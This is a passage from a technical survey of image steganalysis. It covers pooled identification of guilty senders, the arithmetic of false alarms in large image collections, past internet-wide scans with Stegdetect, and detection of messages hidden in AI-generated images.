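|---|---|---|
| Rise in the feature's average | 0.3 | 1 |
| Rise in the average of its square | 0.9 | 1 |

Concentrating the message removes 70% of the evidence from the average of the features but only 10% from the average of their squares. A quadratic kernel compares squares and products of features, so it should work much better against a greedy sender.

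In a test with 100 senders and an nsF5 payload of 0.2 bpnc, Ker and Pevný found that the quadratic kernel worked better against the greedy strategy and the Gaussian kernel worked better against the linear strategy. A likely reason is that Gaussian similarity can't fall below zero. Once an image is very unlike the others, moving it further away adds almost nothing to the distance, so a few such images have little influence, whether they are heavily loaded or innocent but strange. The best kernel depends on the sender's strategy, which the investigator doesn't know. Ker and Pevný used game theory to work out the best choices for both sides.

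Concentrating a message can also help a sender against other detectors. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) found that in many situations a sender should not use every available image. But later research on combining the outputs of single-image detectors complicates this advice. One example is *Practical Strategies for Content-Adaptive Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* by Cogranne, Sedighi and Fridrich (2017). *Observing Bag Gain in JPEG Batch Steganography*, by Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich, studied senders who communicate at a constant rate. Such senders gain security by spreading each message over a group of images, and the gain is largest at a group size that depends on the hiding method, the rate and the cover source. A sender can also run a detector on their own images and adjust the payloads to its response. *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography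 and Pooled Steganalysis*, by Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich, examined this case, including the complication that the investigator's detector will differ from the sender's.

### Why more features made the search worse

Ker and Pevný had no stego examples, so they could shorten the list of 7,850 rich features only by keeping the combinations that vary most. Most of that variation comes from scenes and cameras. With the greedy strategy and a payload of 0.1 bpnc, the F5 sender had an average rank of 40.3 out of 100, not far from the 50.5 expected from guessing.

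Their solution, calibrated least squares, learns useful combinations from example stego images. It looks for a list of weights w, one per feature, that solves

maximise 2 yᵀSw − wᵀCᵀCw − λ‖w‖²

S is the table of features of the stego examples, y lists their payloads, and C is the table of features of clean images. The first term favours combinations that rise with the payload. The second penalises combinations that vary among clean images, and the third prevents extreme weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

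w = (CᵀC + λI)⁻¹Sᵀy

Suppose two independent features rise equally with the payload, but the second has 100 times the variance of the first among clean images. If λ is negligible, the second feature gets a hundredth of the first's weight. The method then finds further combinations, each at right angles to the earlier ones.

F5 examples improved the F5 sender's average rank from 40.3 to 1.6, and examples from another program, Jphide, improved it to 8.8. The table gives average ranks for all five programs at 0.1 bpnc. "Worst other" is the least helpful of the four programs that the guilty sender did not use.

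| Guilty sender's program | Greedy, no examples | Greedy, same program | Greedy, worst other | Linear, no examples | Linear, same program | Linear, worst other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 40.3 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 25.9 |
| nsF5 | 38.0 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 23.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Jphide | 38.4 | 1.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 1.5 | 17.6 |
| Outguess | 26.5 | 1.2 | 11.8 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Steghide | 23.0 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

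Examples from any program were much better than none against greedy senders, but examples from the wrong program could do harm against senders who spread their messages. Jphide examples moved the F5 sender down from 9.5 to 25.9, evidently because the combinations selected with them left out much of what F5 changes. This happened in 3 of the 20 mismatched pairings.

The results for mismatched programs are also somewhat optimistic as a guide to unknown methods. For each pairing, Ker and Pevný used whichever number of combinations, up to 50, gave the best accuracy in the test itself. An investigator facing an unknown program couldn't choose the number this way. Some of the programs, such as F5 and nsF5, are also closely related, and examples from either one worked almost equally well against both.

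Calibrated least squares uses stego images, so only the two "no examples" columns describe a search that learns from clean images alone. They show that such a search had little chance of finding a greedy sender with rich features at this payload.

### Innocent senders with unusual images

A sender can stand out simply because they own an unusual camera. Pevný considers differences between people's cameras and images to be the main cause of false accusations. Sending more images doesn't help an innocent person, because averaging 100 photographs reveals a camera's peculiarities as clearly as it reveals a hidden message.

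The ranking always puts someone first, even if nobody on the network is guilty. Ker and Pevný's main tests included exactly one guilty sender in every trial, so they don't measure how often someone would be accused on a network with no guilty sender. The average rank also doesn't show how often the guilty sender came first. An average of 1.6 could mean that the guilty sender came first in 98% of trials and 31st in the rest, or first in 40% and second in 60%. In the second case, accusing the top-ranked sender would be wrong in most trials.

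The local outlier factor gives innocent senders some protection, because it compares each sender with their nearest neighbours instead of the whole network. Someone who posts only scanned slides will look fairly normal if at least ten others do the same, but a lone scanner owner has no such neighbours. The factor can also protect guilty senders. If eleven people use the same hiding program in the same way, each may have the other ten as nearest neighbours, and none of them will stand out. Ker and Pevný considered multiple guilty senders only briefly.

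Ker and Pevný used two-class detectors to study what makes people's images differ, with images from the nine Flickr users in their work on detectors that have a "don't know" output. They separated three possible differences: where a user's clean images lie in feature space, the direction a message moves them, and how far they move for a given payload. Only the first two mattered in their data.

An investigator searching for an unusual sender can't safely correct for the first difference by subtracting each user's average clean features. Without images known to be clean, the investigator could subtract only a sender's overall average, which would also remove the shift that a message causes in that average.

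To address the second difference, Ker and Pevný hid a small extra message in the image under examination and observed how its features moved. They then gave more weight to detectors trained on users whose image features moved in a similar direction. Depending on the weighting formula, the error for the worst-affected user fell from 13.7% to 11.6% or 11.1%, but the average error fell only from 4.4% to 4.3%. Using only the best-matching detector gave an average error of 5.6% or 6.5%, which was worse than weighting all eight equally. This remedy also requires the investigator to know which hiding program was used, because the extra message must be added with the same program.

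A more convincing way to separate a guilty sender from an innocent one with a strange camera is to recover the message. Pevný and Ker developed a way to find the password when a sender has used it for several images. Many hiding programs store the message length in a short header, and a wrong password usually decodes this header to a wrong length. The investigator estimates the payload yᵢ of each image with a detector and scores every candidate password p by how well its decoded lengths xᵢ(p) fit those estimates:

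log P(p | y₁, …, yₙ) = log P(p) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ(p)) + constant

A rough estimate from one image can't identify the password, but combining estimates from several images can. In 1,000 repetitions with Outguess, six images were enough on average. The investigator has to know which program the sender used and be able to try the right password, so this method can confirm a suspicion raised by the ranking only in favourable cases.

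### Later searches for guilty senders

*Feature Bagging for Steganographer Identification* (2018) proposes a way to use many features without training on stego images. With thousands of features, the distances between senders become similar, so many innocent senders can look as suspicious as the guilty one. The method runs several searches, each on a different sample of the features, and merges the results. This should help if some samples contain many of the features that a message changes, but it doesn't address unusual cameras.

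Most of the later methods train on stego images. *Steganographer detection via enhancement-aware graph convolutional network* (2020) introduced graph neural networks to the problem. *Steganographer detection via a similarity accumulation graph convolutional network* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) represents each sender as a graph whose nodes are images and whose links measure the images' similarity. Stego images from one sender may share traces of the same program, and the network strengthens these shared patterns before classifying the sender. *Steganographer identification of JPEG image based on feature selection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts by reducing the JPEG features to a subset that separates the classes well.

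*Steganographer Detection via Multiple-instance Learning Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zhong and Zhang, 2024) addresses the case where a sender mixes a few stego images with many clean ones. The network gives each image a weight and describes the sender by the weighted average, so that suspicious images can count for more. Investigators can adjust the training to favour a few large weights if they expect the message to be concentrated in a few images, or many small weights if they expect it to be spread out. This is similar to choosing a kernel for the sender's likely strategy, but the network learns the weights from labelled examples.

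Zhong and Zhang trained the network on simulated guilty and innocent senders, then tested it on groups of 100 senders, one of them guilty, with 200 images per sender. The network could find the guilty sender at payloads of 0.1 bits per pixel or more when the sender used S-UNIWARD, a hiding method that chooses where to make changes, and the network had trained on that method. In another test, they trained a single-image detector on S-UNIWARD at 0.2 bits per pixel and averaged its scores over each sender's images. This was effective when more than 10% of the guilty sender's images carried a message, so knowing the method and payload makes the task much easier.

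These tests also leave out the problem of unusual cameras. Zhong and Zhang cut 10,000 greyscale photographs from one public collection into quarters and assigned the quarters to senders at random. Every innocent sender therefore had roughly the same mixture of sources, whereas Ker and Pevný's social-network users had their own cameras, scanners and editing habits. The program also labels the highest-scoring sender guilty every time, so high accuracy in this setting is weak evidence of how often the most unusual user in a real network would be innocent.

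*Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (2025) also combines evidence from many images, in this case generated ones. It applies a likelihood ratio test to batches of images, but the test targets one known hiding method.

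## False alarms in real image collections

Nearly all the images in a real collection contain no hidden message, so a detector that rarely flags a clean image can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Lyu and Farid's 2004 four-sphere detector, for example, caught 65.7% of the largest Jsteg messages in photographs from a single website, with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%.

### The arithmetic of rare messages

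Suppose an investigator runs this detector on a million similar photographs, and one in a thousand hides a large Jsteg message. The detector would flag 657 of the 1,000 images with messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones, so about 6% of its alarms would be correct. If the hidden messages were the smallest Jsteg ones, which the detector caught 12.3% of the time, about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

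If one image in 100,000 hides a large message, the collection contains ten stego images. The detector flags six or seven of them and about 10,000 clean images, so roughly one alarm in 1,500 is correct.

In general, let π be the share of images that hide a message, d the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

Half the alarms are correct when the false-alarm rate is α = πd/(1 − π), where π is the fraction of images that are stego and d is the detection rate. With d = 65.7% and one stego image in 1,000, α is 0.001 × 0.657/0.999, or about 1 false alarm per 1,520 clean images. With one stego image in 100,000, it is about 1 per 152,000. An investigator would need at least that many held-back clean images to set the threshold. The false-alarm rate would have to be even lower, because raising the threshold would also reduce the detection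 rate below 65.7%.

False alarms can outnumber true ones even in a small collection. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* (Bunzel, Steinebach and Liu, 2021) considers a suspect's hard drive with 1,000 images, one of which hides a message. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 50 alarms, of which one would be true. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* (Steinebach, Liu and Ester, 2019) puts uploads to social networks at up to 100 million images a day. At that volume, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about a million innocent images daily.

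### Searches of eBay, Usenet and Google Images

After American news outlets reported that terrorists were hiding messages in online images, Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, downloaded two million images from eBay auctions. They scanned them with Stegdetect, a program that looks for traces of Jsteg, Jphide and an early version of Outguess. These programs overwrite last bits, so Stegdetect measures how closely the counts of neighbouring coefficient values match. It reads the coefficients in the order each program would change them, if that order is known. Because Stegdetect exploits a known flaw, it is neither a one-class nor a two-class detector.

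Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 images, or just under 1%, 15,000 of them for possible use of Jphide. Provos and Honeyman checked these by trying dictionary words as passwords to extract a message from each. In a trial, testing 300 images against 577,000 words took ten days. At that speed, 15,000 images would take 500 days on one computer, or about a month on their cluster of 60 machines, which was about 15 times as fast. The search recovered the passwords for images with known messages that they had planted among the rest, but it found no genuine message.

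The search could easily have missed a few messages. In tests on camera photographs, Stegdetect missed between 15% and 60% of Jphide messages, and an earlier study that Provos and Honeyman cite found that a dictionary could guess nearly 25% of passwords. At the 60% miss rate, the search would find only 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, of Jphide messages. If the collection had held 30 of them, the chance of finding none would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Jphide messages of the size tested were therefore probably rarer than 1 in 67,000 images. For public websites, one in 100,000 seems a more realistic assumption than one in a thousand, at least for Jphide.

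Provos and Honeyman next scanned a million images from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. According to LinuxSecurity's *Investigation of USENET Images for Steganography Detection Techniques*, Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of them. Using a larger dictionary of 1.8 million words and phrases, the researchers again found no hidden message.

The same program had raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a Fuji digital camera. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 15. Provos and Honeyman used those photographs to tune the program, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that many web images are of much lower quality than pictures straight from a camera.

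Later users of Stegdetect got even more alarms. Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz (2013), in *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, ran a newer version on 40,303 images from Google and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They assumed that almost all the images were clean and did not try to extract messages. The share flagged depended heavily on the program's sensitivity setting, which is 1.0 by default:

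| Sensitivity | Google images flagged | Pet photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 13% |
| 1.6 | 17% | 25% |
| 3.2 | 37% | 59% |
| 10 | 62% | 82% |

These figures exclude images that the program set aside as likely false alarms, which made up another 10.8% of the Google images. Most flags were again for Jphide. False-alarm rates can differ even between two halves of one collection. At a sensitivity of 1.6, Stegdetect flagged 25% of the cat pictures and 22% of the dog pictures for Jphide, a difference too large to be chance with 12,500 of each.

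None of these searches used a one-class detector, but they show how a detector with few false alarms on one camera's photographs can behave on mixed images from the web. One-class detectors are especially prone to false alarms on such images.

### Malware in images

Some images in circulation carry hidden data, often as part of a cyberattack. Cyble's *Evasive malware dropped using images* (2022) counted more than 1,800 malware samples that used image steganography over 90 days. Malimban (2026), in *Steganography Secrets*, describes attackers who place such images on ordinary hosting sites to deliver programs that steal information or take control of a computer. Security analysts found these images by investigating attacks, not by scanning a collection for unusual statistics. Neither source gives the number of images examined, so neither can be used to estimate the share π in the formula.

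Many of these images also differ from the stego images that steganalysts study. OPSWAT's *Image Steganography Analysis* describes attackers who convert a malicious program into text, often reverse the text, and append it to a valid image file. The pixels stay the same, so a one-class detector that measures pixels or JPEG coefficients would give the file the same score as the original. Checking for data after the end of the image would find the appended text, and decoding it would confirm what it is.

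Appended data isn't proof of an attack either. Stegdetect reported it in 305 of the Google images that Khalind and colleagues collected. One image had 575 extra bytes, including the label that normally appears near the start of a JPEG file. An analyst can read such data directly, which isn't possible with a strange noise statistic.

### Why clean images look suspicious

Recompression can leave strong traces. Suppose a program saves a photograph with a table entry of 4 for some coefficient, so that its possible values include 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. A website then saves the photograph again with an entry of 3. Dividing these values by 3 and rounding gives 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, so the value 2 almost disappears. Such a gap would be rare in the training images of a detector trained on photographs saved once, and the features that count coefficient values would be far from normal.

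Resizing changes how well neighbouring pixels predict one another. Enlarging a photograph fills in new pixels by averaging old ones, which makes the residuals unusually small. Shrinking it fits the same scene into fewer pixels, so neighbouring pixels differ more. The earlier tests of camera software showed that denoising and sharpening also affect how well neighbouring pixels predict one another. An image on a website may have gone through several of these steps.

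Drawings, logos and screenshots have large areas of a single colour, separated by abrupt edges. Their residuals are zero almost everywhere and very large along the edges, a pattern that no camera photograph would produce. Provos and Honeyman found that Stegdetect wrongly suspected Jsteg in a drawing and Outguess in a painting with a plain background.

Adding recompressed, resized and synthetic images to the clean training set would reduce these false alarms, but the detector would probably miss more messages, as happened when Wu and colleagues used random reference images from ten camera models.

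### Noise in a few hundred pixels

Some clean photographs look suspicious even without any unusual software processing. *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* (Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas, 2025) tests whether random sensor noise in just a few pixels can cause a false alarm.

They needed to know how much each pixel would vary if the camera took the same picture repeatedly. They took 503 outdoor photographs with a Nikon Z7 at its lowest-noise setting, treated these as free of noise, and added simulated noise many times. Then they cut the results into greyscale tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and discarded the smoothest, which left 57,480. They prepared one set without filling in missing colours, so that the noise in each pixel was independent. For a second, more realistic set, they filled in the missing colours and shrank the images.

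For each pixel, let p(m) be the probability that a clean exposure gives the value m. If a hiding method raises the pixel by one with probability β and lowers it by one with the same probability, the probability of m in a stego image is

q(m) = (1 − 2β) p(m) + β p(m − 1) + β p(m + 1)

The pixel's score is log(q(m)/p(m)). Suppose a pixel is 100 in 90% of clean exposures, 99 or 101 in 4.95% each, and 98 or 102 in 0.05% each, and β is 5%. The value 100 is 0.91 times as likely in a stego image as in a clean one. The value 102 is 5.9 times as likely, because a message could easily have raised the pixel from 101. When the scores are added up, one pixel at 102 cancels the evidence from about 18 pixels at 100. A few pixels with rare values can therefore make a clean photograph look like a stego image, even to the best possible test.

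The main detector was a neural network trained on clean tiles and on tiles with S-UNIWARD messages of 0.4 bits per pixel. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues took the 206 clean test tiles (3%) that the network rated most strongly as stego. In each one, they changed the highest-scoring pixels by one step, in whichever direction made them look more normal. On the simpler set, changing an average of 674 pixels, about 1% of the tile, was enough to switch the network's classification to clean. When they chose pixels at random, they had to change about 25% of the tile.

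They also ran the experiment in reverse on the 206 tiles that the network rated most strongly as clean. Changing about 190 well-chosen pixels turned such a tile into a false alarm, compared with about 2,000 pixels chosen at random. An actual message of this size changes about 4,000 pixels. Even fewer well-chosen changes were enough on the more realistic set.

The pixels came only from the noise model and the hiding method's change probabilities, with no feedback from the network, so the result can't be explained as a search for weaknesses peculiar to one network. It suggests that the network had learned something close to the theoretical test. The effect also appeared with two other hiding methods, MiPOD and LSB matching.

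The experiment shows that noise outliers can determine the detector's result, but it gives weaker evidence that they are the usual cause of false alarms. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues don't compare how many outliers appear in flagged tiles and in other clean tiles. They also used only one camera, simulated noise and uncompressed images. They expect a smaller effect in JPEG files, except perhaps at the highest quality settings, because compression removes much of the noise.

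All the detectors in the study were trained on stego images, so how far the finding applies to one-class detectors depends mainly on the features they use. When Kaziakhmedov and colleagues replaced the network with a simpler classifier using 12,753 rich features, the outliers had much less influence. For most tiles, 2,000 changes didn't reverse a false alarm, and 300 changes didn't create one. Rich features are statistics of the whole image, so a few hundred pixels make little difference to them. PF-274 and Lyu and Farid's features also summarise large areas, so one-class detectors that use them should be fairly resistant to outliers.

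A one-class neural network that responds to small local details could be more vulnerable to noise outliers than a two-class network. A two-class network can learn to ignore outliers where the hiding method rarely makes changes, but a one-class network is trained without examples of those changes and might react to rare values anywhere in the image. However, clean training photographs contain noise outliers too. If a builder sets the threshold on held-out photographs from the same camera and settings, the false-alarm rate already includes the alarms that outliers cause. The outliers would then help explain which photographs the detector flags, without raising the rate above its target.

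### How low can the rate go?

Pevný and Ker (2015), in *Towards dependable steganalysis*, tried to make false alarms very rare. They tested two-class detectors on about 4.06 million clean photographs from 43,026 Flickr users and 407,417 photographs in which they had hidden nsF5 messages of 0.5 bpnc. The usual training method treats false alarms and missed messages as equally bad. They instead aimed for the lowest false-alarm rate at which the detector would still catch about half the messages. Their strictest version also used a penalty that grows exponentially with a clean image's resemblance to a stego image.

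The table applies the earlier formula to their results and to Lyu and Farid's one-class detector.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, if 1 in 1,000 hides a message | Alarms that are right, if 1 in 100,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class, 2004 | 65.7% | 1.0% | 6% | 0.07% |
| Two-class, usual thresholds | 99.9% | 0.91% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two-class, strict thresholds | 54.2% | 0.033% | 62% | 1.6% |
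| Two-class, strict thresholds and exponential penalty | 48.8% | 0.0056% | 90% | 8% |

Even if one image in a thousand contained a hidden message, nine in ten of the usual detector's alarms would be false, although the detector is almost perfect by the standards of most papers. The strictest version raises about one false alarm per 18,000 clean images, but misses half the messages. The test was also easy, because the hiding method was known, the payload was large, and all the photographs had the same JPEG quality and came from identified cameras. Ker argued in 2006 that a single image usually doesn't contain enough evidence for a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000, unless the hiding method is deeply flawed.

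Levecque, Klein and colleagues, in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, came closer to a one-class detector with a very low false-alarm rate. Their test needs no stego images, but it works only on JPEG files saved at quality 100, which make up around 15% of uploads to Flickr. At this quality, every entry in the compression table is 1, so compression only rounds the coefficients. Decompressing the file gives pixel values that are not quite whole numbers. Their distances to the nearest whole numbers follow nearly the same distribution whatever the camera or editing software, and a hidden message changes that distribution.

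The test makes this comparison separately for each of the 64 positions in a block. Because this gives it 64 chances of a false alarm, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 64. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, at least one position needs a p-value of 1 in 640,000 or lower.

The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on a million images of independent random pixels, but went well above it on 70,000 varied photographs. Levecque and colleagues suspected this was because errors in smooth areas were correlated and the theoretical distribution was not accurate enough. They excluded smooth blocks from the test and gave no verdict on the 3% of images with too few blocks left. They also replaced the theoretical distribution with measurements from about 100 clean images.

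After these changes, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit even when the limit was below 1 in 10,000. The eventual target is one in a million, but 70,000 photographs are too few to verify that rate. In exchange for the guarantee, the test detected far fewer messages at low false-alarm rates than an existing score based on the variance of the same rounding errors.

### Checking the flagged images

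A second detector could remove many false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the example with one stego image in a thousand, the first detector raises 657 true and 9,990 false alarms. A second detector with the same error rates would keep 432 of the true alarms and 100 of the false ones, so 81% of the remaining alarms would be right. But both detectors are likely to flag the same recompressed photographs and screenshots. If the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, 4,995 would remain and only 8% of the remaining alarms would be right.

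Steinebach and colleagues propose applying different thresholds in turn. A test with few false alarms first picks out a suspicious channel, and a test that misses few messages then checks the images in it. This works best when a sender uses the channel repeatedly, because the share of stego images there is much higher than on the whole network. The first test could still flag an innocent sender with an unusual camera.

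Investigators may find another copy of a flagged image on the suspect's computer. Bunzel and colleagues look for copies with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when software resizes or recompresses an image. They then give the copy they presume is the original the same size, format and JPEG quality as the flagged image and compare the two. This removes most of the variation between scenes and cameras, and improved accuracy considerably in their tests on popular hiding programs. The method fails if the suspect has deleted the original, or if the presumed original also contains a message.

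Extracting a readable message is the most convincing check. This usually requires the right program and password, and a one-class detector identifies neither. One-class detectors are most useful when the hiding method is unknown, but investigators may then have no extraction program to try. A failed password search also doesn't clear the image, since the password may be strong.

Human reviewers can explain some alarms by recognising drawings, screenshots and heavily edited photographs. They can also examine the detector's measurements. Provos and Honeyman plotted Stegdetect's result along the flagged drawing and saw none of the high values that an encrypted Jsteg message would produce at the start. At one minute per image, reviewing the 10,647 alarms in the first example would take 177 hours, more than four working weeks. Reviewers still could not confirm a message in the ordinary-looking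 photographs that remained.

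## Tests on images made by AI generators

Many false alarms in real collections arise because the investigator doesn't know which cameras and software produced the clean images. When the images come from an AI generator, the investigator can know the source exactly. Anyone who has the generator's weights (the numbers that define its neural networks) can run it with the same settings and produce as many clean images as a one-class detector needs.

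A limited literature search found no test of a one-class detector on AI-generated stego images. In the closest studies, which used two-class detectors, some ways of hiding data in generated images left strong traces, while others left nothing the detectors could find in a single image.

### From noise to picture

Most of the generators in these studies are diffusion models. During training, software adds a little random noise to a picture many times over, until almost nothing of the picture remains. Mallet, Cogranne and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is the Source Mismatch an Important Problem for Deepfake Detection?*, give the formula for one step:

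q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(xₜ; √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁, βₜI)

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, and βₜ is the variance of the noise added at step t. If β is 0.02, each step keeps 99% of every value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. After 500 steps, 0.6% of the original value remains. A network learns to reverse these steps. To make a new picture, the generator starts from Gaussian noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt.

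Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A second network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, the latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values. The decoder expands these into 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values in total, so much of the fine detail comes from the decoder.

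### What counts as one source

A camera sensor adds fresh random noise to every photograph. A generator has no sensor, but its images still contain characteristic noise patterns that can link them to the generator. Klier and Baier (2026) report in *Boon or Bane* that this noise is not predominantly additive, contrary to earlier assumptions, so a detector can't treat it as a separate layer on top of the picture. The generator's final component also leaves traces. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, use the fact that many generators share the same kinds of final component.

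Mallet and colleagues define a cover source by the model's components, its settings, the prompt and any later processing, not just the model's weights. To find out which of these matter, they trained neural networks to tell generated images from photographs, then changed one part of the generator at a time. They used about 10,000 generated images per source for training and 2,000 for testing, all in greyscale at 128 by 128 pixels. The results show which changes alter an image's fine statistics, although this is a different task from finding hidden messages.

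When the training and test images came from the same generator, the average error was 0.6–2.4%. When they came from different generators, it was 4.6–31.8%. Changes within one generator had very uneven effects:

| Change after training | Error without the change | Error with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or text encoder (Wuerstchen) | 1.0% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Fine-tuned version (FLUX.1 schnell) | 0.9% | 2.2–4.4% |
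| Decoder (Kandinsky 2.2) | 1.3% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Decoder (Stable Diffusion XL Turbo) | 1.3% | 2.1–24.2% |
| JPEG compression at quality 90 to 60 (Kandinsky 2.2) | 1.3% | 16.3–28.0% |

The prompt had little effect, which helps an investigator who doesn't know what users typed. Compression had a large effect, and so did the decoder in one of the two models. A one-class detector for a generator's output would therefore need to be trained on clean images from the same decoder, saved in the same way. Otherwise it could flag every image from a service just because the service had changed its JPEG settings.

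### Messages added to the finished image

A sender can generate a picture, save it as a JPEG and then change its coefficients to hide a message, as with a photograph. The changes disturb the same statistics, so a one-class detector could use the same features and train on clean images from the generator.

In the master's thesis *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, Pristauz-Telsnigg tested two-class detectors on AI-generated images. The hidden messages had a payload of 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient. The test sets held 10,000 images from each of four generators at each JPEG quality, plus 10,000 photographs for comparison. The first detector was a ready-made network trained on photographs from the ALASKA2 collection. The others were copies of it, each retrained on clean and stego images from a single generator.

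The table gives average errors for the hiding method J-UNIWARD, at the best threshold for each test. "Other generators" gives the range for the three networks retrained on the remaining generators.

| Test images | Trained on photographs, quality 75 | Same generator, quality 75 | Other generators, quality 75 | Trained on photographs, quality 95 | Same generator, quality 95 | Other generators, quality 95 |
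|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamshaper | 11.1% | 2.3% | 4.1–6.3% | 45.7% | 8.4% | 11.3–17.1% |
| PixArt Alpha | 18.6% | 1.0% | 3.3–4.5% | 45.2% | 6.3% | 12.9–16.4% |
| Playground | 19.0% | 1.6% | 6.1–8.2% | 49.3% | 7.4% | 16.2–17.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 35.9% | 6.6% | 10.1–15.3% | 49.0% | 17.6% | 28.3–28.8% |
| Photographs | 27.1% | – | – | 47.4% | – | – |

At quality 95, the network trained on photographs did little better than guessing on generated images. Pristauz-Telsnigg attributes this mainly to cover-source mismatch. But the network did just as badly on photographs from the collection it was trained on, and at quality 75 it did better on images from three of the four generators than on photographs. The switch to generated images therefore can't explain the whole failure. One possible other cause is that the original network was trained on payloads from 0.05 to 0.50, while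 the retrained ones were trained only on the payload used in the test.

Retraining greatly reduced the error. The error rates on images from the same generator may be too low, because the test sets may include images from the training sets. The error rates for other generators don't have this problem and are still far below those of the network trained on photographs, so what a detector learns from one generator partly carries over to others. This fits the conclusion of *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* that remedies for the mismatch exist. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a comparison of eight detectors, also found that accuracy can fall when the covers or the hiding method change.

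The networks came from Aletheia, an open-source toolkit that includes a check on whether a detector suits an unfamiliar set of images. The check hides a second message in each image and counts how often the detector's score fails to rise. For J-UNIWARD at quality 95, the network trained on photographs had a reliability of 0.50–0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, so an analyst who ran the check would have had reason to distrust its results. But the check works only if the analyst knows which hiding method to use for the second message.

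These results show that a detector trained on labelled examples can detect J-UNIWARD in generated images, but not that a one-class detector could. On photographs, the one-class detectors of Wu and colleagues barely beat guessing against J-UNIWARD, even at a payload of 0.6.

### Messages carried by the starting noise

A sender can also choose the starting noise so that it encodes the message. The receiver runs the generator backwards to recover an approximation of the noise, then reads the message from it. Some schemes instead encode the message in the random noise that certain generators add between steps. Either way, nobody alters the image after it is generated. The only possible trace is a change in the distribution of the noise, and therefore of the images it produces.

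Whether a hidden message changes the distribution of the noise depends on the encoding. Suppose the sender draws Gaussian values, then makes each one positive for a message bit of 1 and negative for a 0. If the encrypted bits are random, the result has exactly the distribution of ordinary noise. If the sender instead writes +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0, the average is still 0 and the variance is still 1, but the kurtosis, which reflects how common extreme values are, is 1 instead of 3.

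For clean noise with 16,384 values, the kurtosis has a standard deviation of 0.04. A one-class detector that measured kurtosis could easily catch the second encoding without being trained on it. If recovering the noise added Gaussian errors as large as the noise, the encoding's kurtosis would be 2.5, still about 13 standard deviations from the value for clean noise. Actual recovery errors depend on the picture, so the kurtosis would vary more across clean images and the margin would be smaller.

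Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography*, prove that if the generator is deterministic and exactly reversible, the relative entropy between clean and stego images equals that between clean and stego noise. In principle, then, examining the noise instead of the image loses nothing. In practice, rounded pixel values and approximate steps make the reversal inexact, and the investigator rarely knows the prompt.

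Their detector runs the generator in reverse, without a prompt, to recover the noise, then computes ten features from it. Five are the noise's mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis and interquartile range. The other five are the same statistics after a cosine transform, which splits the noise into wave patterns. They trained a two-class classifier on these features with 1,800 pairs of clean and stego images, and tested it on 200 pairs. For comparison, they trained four neural networks on the images themselves, using 6,000 pairs, and tested them on 1,000.

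In the simplest test, the clean and stego images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same settings. The table gives the share of images each detector classified correctly.

| Hiding scheme | Best of four image networks | Noise features |
|---|---|---|
| Message to Noise | 50.3% | 52.2% |
| Gaussian Shading | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| StegaDDPM | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| mas-GRDH | 51.9% | 51.1% |
| GSD | 50.8% | 99.6% |
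| Message to Centered Binary | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Message to Binary | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| LDStega | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| CRoSS | 93.7% | 85.7% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four schemes as preserving the noise distribution, and no detector did much better than guessing on them. GSD hides data in the cosine transform of the noise. Examining the noise helped to detect it, while the image networks missed it completely. CRoSS, which hides a whole picture, was the only detectable scheme on which an image network beat the noise features.

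The noise features look well suited to a one-class detector. There are only ten, so irrelevant ones would do less harm than in the long feature lists used for photographs, and anyone with the generator can measure the features' normal range. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a detector. Their classifier learned which features to use from examples of each scheme, so a one-class version would probably catch fewer messages.

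Accuracy with the noise features also stayed above 95% for GSD, LDStega and both binary schemes when the generator, the number of steps and the strength of the prompt's influence all varied. The detector always used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to recover the noise, so a detector of this kind might work without an exact copy of the sender's generator.

### A misleading gain in accuracy

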